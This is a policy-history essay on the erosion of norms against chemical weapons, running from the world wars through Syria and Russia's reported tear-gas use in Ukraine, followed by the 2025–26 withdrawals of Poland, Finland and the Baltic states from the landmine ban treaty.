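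The Moscow example is persuasive, but Normandy is harder for Devereaux to explain. Troops landing on a beach are crowded and cannot manoeuvre, so for a few hours a modern army resembles a static one. Price thinks gas could well have been decisive there, and attributes Hitler's restraint largely to fear of retaliation. Germany also had nerve gas, which was much deadlier than earlier gases and which Allied intelligence had almost completely missed, yet it held back even in a war for survival. This restraint counts against Devereaux's forecast that gas will "come screaming back" if it ever becomes effective, though Allied bombers could have retaliated by dropping older gases on German cities.

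Price also replies that gas might have become more useful if the stigma had not kept armies from refining it as they refine other weapons. Price cites a postwar German account in which legal restraints were part of the reason Germany gave gas low priority when allocating resources. If Price is right, the norm caused some of the military weakness that Devereaux describes. The size of that effect is unknown, since no country developed gas without the stigma.

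### Marshall's proposal

The Pacific war is a clearer test because most of the usual restraints on using gas had weakened by the spring of 1945. Japanese soldiers were fighting to the death from caves and tunnels, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service had called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against such defences. Germany, the enemy best able to retaliate, surrendered in early May. Japan could still have used gas on Chinese troops, but it had little means of reaching American cities. President Roosevelt, who had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, had died in April, and Price writes that Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's personal dislike of gas. Wartime propaganda had also made much of the American public more willing to accept the use of gas against the Japanese.

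On 29 May 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, using gas in a limited way against the last pockets of resistance on outlying islands. According to a note by John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, Marshall wanted to avoid the losses that American troops were suffering. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, and that troops need not use it near civilians. He expected public opinion to be a difficulty, but thought the government might be able to deal with it.

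American forces never used gas against Japan. Planners found that invading the home islands would take far more gas than the United States had in stock, and Japan surrendered in August 1945, before the invasion began. Price considers the timing lucky and asks what would have happened if the island campaign had lasted another year or two.

Marshall did not reason like someone under a taboo. The army's most senior officer compared gas with the alternatives, estimated the political damage and found the case for it respectable. He also used the argument from humanity that Senator Reed had made in the 1920s. Price and Tannenwald believe the taboo gradually silenced that argument, but Marshall could still make it in 1945, at least in private. Dolan's clash of duties explains his motive well. Yet Marshall thought the use of gas needed defending and treated public opinion as an obstacle, which nobody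 had to do for flamethrowers. This suggests that gas was subject to an ordinary norm rather than a taboo.

This is the hardest case for Devereaux's argument. The defenders were static and the attackers modern, so conventional firepower should have been enough. It was enough to win, but Marshall thought gas could reduce American deaths.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and maintained that neither counted as chemical warfare. Armies had used irritants in the First World War, and *From irritant to tear-gas* (Arms Control Law, 2020) traces how governments later came to regard them as "non-lethal". American troops used tear gas to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers so that soldiers did not have to go in after them. The enemy had no comparable chemical arsenal to retaliate with.

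Because the United States had not yet joined the Geneva Protocol, the dispute was about what the wider norm covered. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution that treated the use of any toxic chemical agent in war as contrary to international law. The resolution was not binding and did not stop the practice. Controversy at home and abroad probably had more effect. When the United States finally joined the protocol in 1975, President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides and riot control agents in war, with some exceptions.

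During the Vietnam War, the United States weakened the ban on chemical weapons by reading it narrowly, so that it didn't cover tear gas or herbicides. Other states later partly reversed this. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, and its preamble recognises the prohibition on herbicides, but the United States still identifies some military roles for irritants. It never used lethal gas in Vietnam, and Price thinks this strengthened the tradition of non-use. A more sceptical explanation is that tear gas worked well enough to make lethal gas unnecessary, in which case the exception for tear gas protected the rest of the ban.

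### Iraq and the 1993 convention

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and its army soon bogged down. It first used gas to stop mass infantry assaults and later to prepare its own attacks. Iranian units sometimes lacked enough rifles, let alone protective equipment, and Iran had little ability to retaliate in kind. Devereaux's argument explains this, because both armies were static and Iraq used gas out of weakness.

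Iraq faced almost no penalty for using chemical weapons against Iran. The Reagan administration played the attacks down. In May 1988 the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war, but it told both sides to refrain and did not name Iraq as the offender or impose sanctions. Iraq also used gas on its own Kurdish population. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, sees the weak reaction as part of an older pattern in which governments quietly tolerated gas outside the industrialised world. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, appealed to the same distinction in July 1988, telling Europeans, "You are living on a civilized continent."

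Yet Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule against it. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that those who won't admit using a weapon reinforce the idea that it is aberrant.

The stronger response came after the war, in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price treats it as the international community's answer to Iraq, which is partly true, but negotiators had been working on a convention since well before the war, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier. The debate had also shifted from use to possession. Several Arab governments refused to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones, but hardly anyone defended the use of gas.

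The convention ended the 1925 arrangement under which states kept gas to deter gas attacks. Its members have to destroy their stocks and can no longer lawfully retaliate in kind, so they must rely on conventional force, sanctions or the threat of them.

Devereaux points out that the United States and Russia refused to join the bans on mines and cluster munitions but agreed to dismantle their chemical arsenals, which suggests that they expected to need mines and cluster munitions but not gas. Price partly agrees that power was involved. Around 1900 people feared gas as a future weapon of the strong, but a century later it had become a weapon of the weak, so the great powers had an interest in suppressing it. The ban also makes gas less useful once the stocks are gone because, as Devereaux notes, a government that suddenly wanted it in a major war would have to start production from scratch.

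Devereaux's account therefore explains who has used gas since 1945 better than Price's does. It is much weaker at explaining why governments banned gas in the 1920s, when their experts wanted to keep it, or why American commanders in the Pacific did not use it. Strong armies have rarely had to choose whether to use gas when it offered a real gain and the enemy could do little in return. Marshall's choice is the clearest example, and the war ended before Truman had to decide.

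### What the archives can establish

Official papers are good evidence of who asked for gas, who refused and what reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence of whether those were the real reasons. In July 1944 Churchill wanted to use gas on Germany. The British Chiefs of Staff advised against it while assuring him that the Allies could strike a massive blow if ordered to, and he accepted their advice without being convinced by it. The historian Ulf Schmidt, in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), doubts that the stocks were large enough for such a blow. He suggests that the chiefs may have overstated their readiness to satisfy Churchill while working to keep gas out of the war. If so, their memorandum is misleading about both what they could do and what they wanted.

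Some records were also incomplete from the start. Britain's official figures listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed in the First World War, of whom 6,062 died, and defenders of gas used such numbers to argue that it was humane. Documents declassified much later showed that the statistics had left out entire categories of victims. Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* reports that a US War Department file on Japan's gas warfare remained secret until 1984. The subject had come up only briefly at the Tokyo war crimes trials, and nobody was convicted for it. This left much less testimony about motive, which is one reason the explanation for the 1941 Indochina order remains a presumption.

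Historians even disagree about what happened. Price mentions a claim that Hitler ordered the use of gas late in the war and his generals refused, but Schmidt writes that Hitler never gave such an order. Devereaux says Soviet forces appear to have used gas in Afghanistan, but Price says nobody has substantiated the allegation.

A norm against a weapon can grow even when people don't know why the weapon went unused. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in June 1990, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons in battle, so they must be especially reprehensible. Nobody in the room knew why Germany had held back. "We do know it did not happen," the speaker said. Germany probably held back mainly because it feared Allied retaliation, but half a century later senators were treating its restraint as a moral precedent.

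## Chemical attacks in Syria and Ukraine

Many governments hoped the Chemical Weapons Convention would prevent a repeat of the Iran–Iraq War, when Iraq used gas against Iran and faced almost no penalty. Syria and Russia have since strained the convention most. Syria's air force dropped chemical bombs on towns its opponents held, and continued after Syria joined the convention in 2013. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of more than 14,000 chemical attacks since 2022. Much of the evidence in both cases concerns chlorine and tear gas, which any state may lawfully own for uses such as water treatment and policing.

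### Counting attacks and naming attackers

Proving that a chemical was used is easier than proving who used it, and the OPCW has mostly kept the two tasks apart. In 2014 it set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria, whose staff interviewed witnesses, examined samples and judged whether an attack had happened. The mission had no authority to assign blame. A joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW did that, and it blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism in the UN Security Council in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team within the organisation. The team names a culprit when it finds reasonable grounds, a lower standard than a criminal court's.

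The team's remit covers only Syria. Elsewhere, a government can investigate an attack on its own territory and ask the OPCW for technical help. OPCW staff have visited Ukraine three times on this basis, and OPCW-vetted laboratories tested the samples. The resulting reports identify a chemical but not who used it. Only Ukraine's investigators, who work for one side in the war, have formally attributed an attack.

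Outside researchers also compile datasets from videos, witnesses and medical reports. These datasets can cover hundreds of attacks that inspectors never reach, but the evidence for each attack is weaker. Totals from different sources therefore can't be compared directly. The best-known dataset on Syria contains 336 attacks that passed the researchers' screening. Ukraine's total comes from its armed forces, and a single case may involve one grenade.

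### Syria

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, prepared air strikes but asked Congress to approve them first. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*, President Bashar al-Assad destroyed a large part of the arsenal but kept some weapons and used them on a small scale to stay in power.

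Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, published the dataset of 336 attacks in *Nowhere to Hide* (2019). They attributed about 98 per cent of the attacks to Assad's forces and the rest to the Islamic State. Around 90 per cent came after Ghouta, so most came after the deal that was meant to end Syria's chemical war. Most involved chlorine, which Syria did not have to surrender because it has so many civilian uses, though using it as a weapon is as illegal as using sarin.

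Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the attacks were part of a strategy of collective punishment. The Syrian government bombed opposition towns to make life there impossible, and chemical bombs, often dropped by the same helicopters as ordinary ones, added to the terror. The Foreign Policy Research Institute judges the attacks largely ineffective in achieving military objectives. The disagreement is partly about what the objective was. Chlorine bombs killed few people each and seldom won ground directly, but the gas sinks into cellars, so it made them unsafe for families sheltering from explosives. In Douma, the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta, the remaining rebels agreed to leave the day after a chlorine attack in April 2018. They were already surrounded and close to defeat, so the attack may only have hastened their surrender.

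Syria fits Bret Devereaux's argument that gas appeals to weak armies. Assad's army was short of reliable infantry, and its opponents could not retaliate with gas. The army needed no new technology, because it used an old industrial chemical and aircraft it already had.

The OPCW's attribution team reported in April 2020 that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In later reports, the team blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in 2018 and on Douma, where 43 people were killed, and the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. These findings are few compared with the 336 attacks in the dataset, but the inspectors had access to laboratories and used a stated standard of proof. The sarin findings also contradict Syria's claim to have given up its whole arsenal.

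#### What punishment changed

Syria's government faced four main penalties or threats of one, and they had different effects.

The threat of air strikes in 2013 probably achieved the most, although no missile was fired. It led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up most of its nerve agent, which was far more lethal than the rest of its arsenal. This made mass killing with gas harder, but chemical attacks did not become rarer because the government soon turned to chlorine.

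In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attacking aircraft had flown from. Chlorine attacks continued, and the Douma attack came a year later. This resembles the pattern the CSIS brief describes, in which an attacker gains from a series of small attacks while outsiders punish only the most shocking. The missile strike may have discouraged the use of sarin in particular, since investigators have confirmed no later sarin attack.

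After the Douma attack, American, British and French forces struck three sites that they linked to the chemical programme. Credible reports of chemical attacks then became very rare. The strikes may explain the decline, but Assad had also just retaken Eastern Ghouta and needed gas less, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The following year, Schneider and Lütkefend thought governments should concentrate on the helicopters that dropped both chemical and conventional bombs, since the chemical attacks depended on them.

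The OPCW imposed its own penalty in April 2021, when its members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. No state had lost its rights in this way before. The vote mattered for the norm because most of those voting were willing to penalize Syria. But the suspension did little harm to the Syrian government and came three years after the last large attack. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with chemical weapons.

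E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* describes a widespread belief at the time that the international reaction had reinforced the prohibition, even though the strikes threatened in 2013 never happened and few of those responsible for the attacks were likely to face trial. This belief had some basis, since Syria always denied using gas, and the effort to assign blame produced an investigative body that had not existed when Iraq attacked Iran. But other armies could see that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons hundreds of times and remained in office for more than a decade after Ghouta.

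### What the evidence from Ukraine establishes

Russia destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile by 2017 and remains a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars it from using tear gas as a method of warfare.

An early piece of public evidence came from Russian state television. On 2 May 2023 its main evening news showed troops using tear gas dropped from drones to clear Ukrainian soldiers from positions in the Donetsk region. Germany (2023) told the OPCW's member states that in July it had asked Russia about the broadcast and received no answer.

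In May 2024 the American government accused Russia of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a more toxic substance that armies used in the First World War. The Kremlin called the accusation baseless. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services described Russia's use of tear gas and chloropicrin as "standard practice" and said it was intensifying, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025). They said the aim was to force Ukrainian soldiers out of cover so that conventional weapons could kill them. The United States repeated the chloropicrin accusation to the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026 in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026).

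The evidence for tear gas in Ukraine includes independent laboratory work, while the case for chloropicrin rests on intelligence that governments have not published in full. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons* noted that the organisation did not name Russia. In a second report, in February 2025, the OPCW confirmed a riot control agent in three incidents from the previous October, near the villages of Marivka and Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025). *Ukraine* (2026) summarised these two reports and a third as all confirming CS.

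#### How many cases

Ukraine's current count, released on 17 November 2026, is more than 14,000 cases of Russian chemical weapons use since 2022. The governments that condemned Russia the following week repeated this figure. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) adds that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of the cases.

Ukraine told the Executive Council in early 2025 that it had recorded more than 6,900 cases in the two years to February 2025, or about 290 a month, with 844 in a single month that winter. By March 2026 the total had passed 12,500, an average of about 430 a month since February 2025. The rise to more than 14,000 by November averages about 190 a month. These totals are rounded down, but even if the latest were 14,900, the average since March would be about 300. The recorded pace has therefore fallen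 from its peak, though Ukraine's defence ministry was still describing consistent use along the entire front in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022*. The fall may reflect fewer attacks or less diligent reporting by units.

Nobody outside Ukraine has checked most of these cases. In an early-2025 statement, Ukraine said that the overwhelming majority involved munitions of unspecified type, that more than 2,160 soldiers had sought medical care, and that three had died from acute poisoning by an unknown substance. The total is best read as a count of the chemical attacks Ukrainian units believed they had suffered. The video, laboratory results and intelligence findings make it likely that a large share of the reports are correct, but they don't establish how many.

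#### The 79-page investigation

On 17 November 2026, the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian report to its members. Some accounts make it sound like the OPCW's own. The report covers one attack, on 20 September 2024. According to the investigators, a Russian drone dropped a grenade containing CS, a tear gas, on a border-guard post near Illinka. They combined laboratory results and physical remains with a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Meduza, citing the Associated Press, called it the first investigation to link the tear gas in Ukraine to Russia's military.

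OPCW staff also reviewed how the Ukrainians had collected samples, examined digital evidence and recorded who handled each item. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) explains that the staff found these procedures consistent with the organisation's standards but did not say who was responsible for the attacks. Their review makes tampering less likely, but the finding still comes from one of the warring parties, not from the OPCW.

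Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named the commander of a Russian air assault regiment as a suspect. They allege that he ordered the use of chemical grenades in the same area and that his troops dropped at least seven between September 2024 and January 2025. He has not stood trial, and Ukraine may never be able to bring him before a court.

#### Russia's answer

Russia denies using illegal munitions. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If Tarabrin is right, the investigation would lose much of its evidence linking the attack to Russian forces, but the laboratory finding of CS would stand.

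Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. Its foreign ministry has sent the OPCW about 40 notes in three years, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tarabrin alleged that Russian forces had found smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions, and that Ukraine had used chloropicrin against a school in occupied Donetsk. Kommersant's *Россия призвала к разработке конвенции против химического терроризма* (2026) reports his later complaint that Western governments dismissed Russia's sample results as disinformation. Ukraine denies using such weapons.

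Ukraine's accusations have more independent support than Russia's. OPCW laboratories have confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, and Russian television broadcast its use. No comparable independent result supports Russia's accusations so far. Russia has been discussing a visit by OPCW experts, which would be the obvious way to get one. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries instead asked the UN Secretary-General to review the UN's separate procedure for investigating chemical and biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

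#### Thirty-four states or thirty-five

On 25 November 2026 a group of governments called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents in Ukraine. Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*, counted 34 countries, including Ukraine, as well as the European Union. *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), a Reuters account in Dunya News, also gives 34, while Vivdych gives 35.

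Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026), a Polish news agency report, lists the signatories as all 27 EU members plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. That makes 35 states, or 34 without Ukraine, which probably explains the lower count.

The 35 signatories make up less than a fifth of the OPCW's 193 members, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The United States did not sign either, although it had accused Russia in March. It had also joined Switzerland, Türkiye and others in a 2025 UN statement, delivered by Lithuania, that made much the same complaint.

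Other penalties have been modest. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, though mainly because of the invasion as a whole. In 2024 Britain sanctioned the Russian military's chemical defence troops and two defence ministry centres, which it accused of helping to develop and deploy the weapons, according to the BBC's *UK sanctions Russian troops over chemical weapons use in Ukraine*. UNN's *В ЕС призвали привлечь Россию к ответственности за применение химического оружия* (2026) reported that the EU was preparing further sanctions in the autumn of 2026. But extra sanctions for tear gas add little, because Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion and has less to fear from breaking one more rule.

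### Why the weakest agents come first

The chlorine used in Syria and the tear gas used in Ukraine are among the least lethal and most familiar chemicals an army could choose. Several features of the ban make it weakest against such chemicals.

Inspectors can destroy a stock of sarin because it has no peaceful use, but they can't confiscate the chlorine that a country uses to clean its water or the tear gas that its police carry. A state can own both without raising suspicion, and its army doesn't need a secret factory to use them as weapons. The treaty restricts how states use these chemicals, which is harder to verify than what they possess.

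Familiarity with tear gas also reduces the stigma of using it in war. People who have seen police use it on demonstrators may find it hard to think of the same grenade as a chemical weapon. Russian television reported its use as ordinary news from the front, which it would hardly have done with a nerve agent. Because most victims recover, no single attack is likely to shock foreign governments into acting, as the Ghouta attack did.

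The old argument that gas is humane can hold for irritants when soldiers use them to capture people they would otherwise have shot. If the Dutch and German intelligence services are right, the argument fails in Ukraine, because the gas there makes it easier to shoot soldiers who would have been safe in a shelter. Governments also banned irritants in war because soldiers under attack can't tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical and may respond as though they had been attacked with one.

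The E-International Relations essay blames part of the weakness on the taboo itself. When people treat chemical weapons as unthinkable, they stop asking why the ban exists and have no ready answer to cases at its edge. Officials who want to protect the ban may also keep awkward cases off the agenda for fear of diluting it. The essay concludes that the features that make a taboo strong can also help to undo it. Ilchmann and Revill (2014), in *Chemical and Biological Weapons in the 'New Wars'*, raised a similar concern about "creeping legitimization". The war in Ukraine supports only part of this argument. Governments did argue against an edge case there, repeatedly and in public, but they imposed no serious penalty, and Russia's reported use continued.

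It is less clear whether tolerating weak agents leads to the use of strong ones. In the First World War, armies used irritants before chlorine, which supports the concern that it does. But the United States used tear gas in Vietnam for years without moving on to lethal gas, and Syria moved from sarin towards chlorine, a weaker agent. In Ukraine, thousands of attacks have been reported, but independent laboratories have confirmed only tear gas. Confirmation of chloropicrin would be the strongest evidence so far of a move to stronger agents.

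The deadliest chemical agents have also reappeared, but away from the battlefield. The Foreign Policy Research Institute regards Russia's Novichok nerve agents as the most serious example of the taboo's erosion. Britain blamed Russia for using one against Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in 2018, which Russia denied. In 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX. Armies seem to use weak agents often, while secret services rarely use strong ones and deny it when they do, and both expect to keep the consequences small.

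#### Incapacitating agents

Incapacitating agents act on the brain to make people unconscious or helpless, whereas riot control agents briefly irritate the eyes and lungs. Some governments have wanted incapacitating agents for hostage rescues. Supporters argue that putting everyone in a building to sleep could kill fewer people than an armed assault would, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement.

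Russian forces used an incapacitating gas in 2002, when armed Chechens took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. The gas killed at least 125 hostages, according to the E-International Relations essay. Critics argue that nobody can give a safe dose to a crowd of people who differ in age and health. According to the essay, the line between policing, counter-terrorism and war is also often unclear, so a government could develop such agents for its police and then find a military use for them, and advances in neuroscience may widen the range of agents available. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in 2013 that police should use no toxic chemicals as weapons except riot control agents.

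In December 2021 the OPCW's members voted, over Russia's opposition, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes the convention allows. The decision closed much of the legal gap for these chemicals. But the convention has plainly banned tear gas on the battlefield since coming into force in 1997, which suggests that clearer wording alone won't stop a state that expects little punishment.

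### Trenches and drones

For much of the war in Ukraine, the front has moved slowly and both sides have dug in. These are the oldest conditions for gas warfare, now combined with a new means of delivery. The Kyiv Independent's *UK slaps sanctions on Russian forces for chemical weapons use in Ukraine* reports that the US State Department thought Russia was probably using chemical weapons to dislodge Ukrainian forces from fortified positions.

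Cheap drones make such attacks easier because a small unit can reach a particular trench without artillery or aircraft and without sending its soldiers close. Ukraine stated in March 2026 that drones often delivered the grenades. The defence ministry describes Russian chemical use as sporadic in 2023 and much more intense from 2024, while both armies were flying more and more small drones.

Drones can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also improve the lawful alternative. A drone that can carry a tear gas grenade can carry an explosive one. Cheap drones raise the value of both weapons, so the banned weapon's military advantage over the lawful one need not grow. Explosives may not reach soldiers in well-covered trenches and dugouts, but tear gas can drive them out. Without such shelter, drone crews would have little reason to prefer tear gas.

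Germany and Iraq used gas on static fronts without small drones, but armies in many recent wars have used drones without any confirmed use of gas. The most plausible explanation is that trench warfare makes Russian troops want irritants, and drones help them use irritants so often and in such small amounts. Low penalties also matter. Ukraine has not openly retaliated in kind, and foreign governments have added little to the punishment Russia already faced.

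The available data can't separate the effects of trench warfare and drones. Ukraine has not published a breakdown of its cases by means of delivery, and the munition was not identified in most of the early ones. Drones might also have increased the number of recorded attacks by giving Ukrainian units more video of them. Comparing sectors of the front would be a useful test. If trenches matter most, chemical cases should fall where the line starts to move, even if the number of drones there stays the same.

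## Landmines and cluster munitions: use, membership and withdrawal

Dug-in armies have long valued landmines, and in Ukraine the drones that drop tear gas also lay mines. Unlike the ban on gas, the treaties on mines and cluster munitions have eroded through open withdrawal. Syria and Russia denied using gas and stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas five European governments left the mine treaty. One of them, Lithuania, had already left the treaty on cluster munitions.

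### What the mine treaty achieved

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, campaigned for the Mine Ban Treaty in the 1990s and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Because the treaty has no inspectors, the coalition checks compliance in a yearly survey. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 member states had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still held mines long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, which did so without joining the treaty.

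Members also have to clear mined land within ten years, though they can ask for more time. In 2024 they declared about 1,115 square kilometres safe and destroyed at least 105,640 mines. About 80 per cent of that land needed no digging, because survey teams concluded from records and interviews that it probably held no mines. Physical clearance is much slower, and 26 of the 32 members with current deadlines have been clearing land for 20 years or more. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a summary by the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG).

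The treaty also seems to have influenced states outside it. The Arms Control Association recounts that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty came into force, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, exported none until 2024 and gave more money for clearance than any other country. The stigma was probably one reason, but American forces also had enough aircraft and guided weapons to do without mines, so their restraint is weaker evidence of the norm's influence.

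In 1997, 142 states voted for the UN's yearly resolution supporting the treaty. In 2024, 173 did, and Russia cast the only vote against.

Despite these gains, casualties have risen recently. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report on *Landmine Monitor 2026*, mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase over 2024. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891. Syria had 1,602, largely because people were returning to land mined during the civil war.

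The rise therefore doesn't reflect the European withdrawals, the first of which took effect four days before the year ended. Many of Syria's victims stepped on weapons from a war that was already over, which supports the charge that mines go on harming civilians after the fighting stops.

### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security environment.

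| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Its military's earlier view | Plans for new mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | December 2024: no current need to leave | Would lay mines only once fighting began |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | January 2024: advised against leaving | Would lay mines only once fighting began |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None on record here | Intends to make them |
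| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 2022: mines not a critical capability | Intends to make them; wants one million |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | None on record here | Intends to make them |

Earlier military advice conflicts with the governments' case for leaving. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces studied whether to withdraw and recommended staying in the treaty. Their commander, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other modern weapons could achieve the same or greater effect. He added that mines were only a small part of a system of obstacles, did little against mechanised infantry and would need soldiers to watch them around the clock, even in peacetime. Major General Andrus Merilo, who commands Estonia's forces, made similar points to a parliamentary committee that December. Three months later both governments were preparing to leave.

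No new mine or drone appeared in those three months that could explain the reversal. Liang mentions a political change: the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend its NATO allies. Small states whose defence plans depend on allied troops arriving in time would have good reason to want anything that slows an attacker. The link to the reversal is an inference, since the ministers' statement blamed Russia and did not criticise Washington.

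The five governments had another reason to hurry, because the treaty keeps a state at war from leaving. ICDS, a defence think tank in Estonia, argues that Ukraine's predicament helps explain the withdrawals, because the five governments wanted to leave while they lawfully could. On this reading, they wanted the option to use mines and need not have expected to use them. The rule may have encouraged frightened members to leave early, although the treaty's drafters presumably meant it to stop members from leaving when they were most tempted to.

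Finland is now moving to rebuild its landmine stockpile. It had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the Ottawa Convention, finishing in 2015. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that leaving would allow Finland to start planning to reintroduce them. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticised a plan to acquire a million more. By November 2026 Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of mines between them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

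Other members complained but imposed no penalty. At their meeting in December 2025 they recorded their "regret" and described the withdrawals as a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak. Canada, which had led the negotiations for the treaty and has troops in Latvia, also expressed regret but blamed Russia. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found the public reaction relatively muted. The withdrawing states thus faced little censure, and they could probably foresee that, since their closest allies were also the treaty's leading supporters and needed them on NATO's eastern border.

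### Do anti-personnel mines still work?

ICDS uses the war in Ukraine to argue that mines help defenders. In the summer and autumn of 2022, Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions and drove Russian units into disorderly retreat. Russia then built a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. Ukraine attacked the line in the summer of 2023 but failed to break through.

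According to ICDS, mines slow an advance and steer it into places where artillery, aircraft and drones can strike it. They also frighten soldiers, and each wounded soldier needs others to carry him away. These effects help an outnumbered defender most. The Baltic states are building a fortified belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders, and they plan to add anti-personnel mines to it if fighting starts. ICDS adds that announcing such plans may deter an attack by showing that a country is willing to use mines.

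The failure of the 2023 offensive shows that minefields can be very effective when an army covers them with fire, but it doesn't show how much the banned mines added, because Russian minefields contained two kinds of mine. Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, stop tanks and armoured carriers. Anti-personnel mines, which it does ban, stop soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines by hand or advancing on foot. ICDS acknowledges that its tactical discussion covers both kinds together. The military utility of anti-personnel mines depends on how they compare with the best lawful alternative, which here includes anti-vehicle mines, artillery, drones, and explosives that a watching soldier sets off.

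Defenders could answer that the war has changed since then. Drones have made armoured vehicles so vulnerable that both armies often attack with a few soldiers on foot, against whom anti-vehicle mines are useless. In April 2025 a Ukrainian unit published footage of drones dropping anti-personnel mines to stop Russian soldiers from creeping up on its positions. If small groups on foot remain the usual form of attack, the advice that Baltic and Finnish officers gave before 2025 may understate what anti-personnel mines can do, and Kalniņš's objection about mechanised infantry would matter less.

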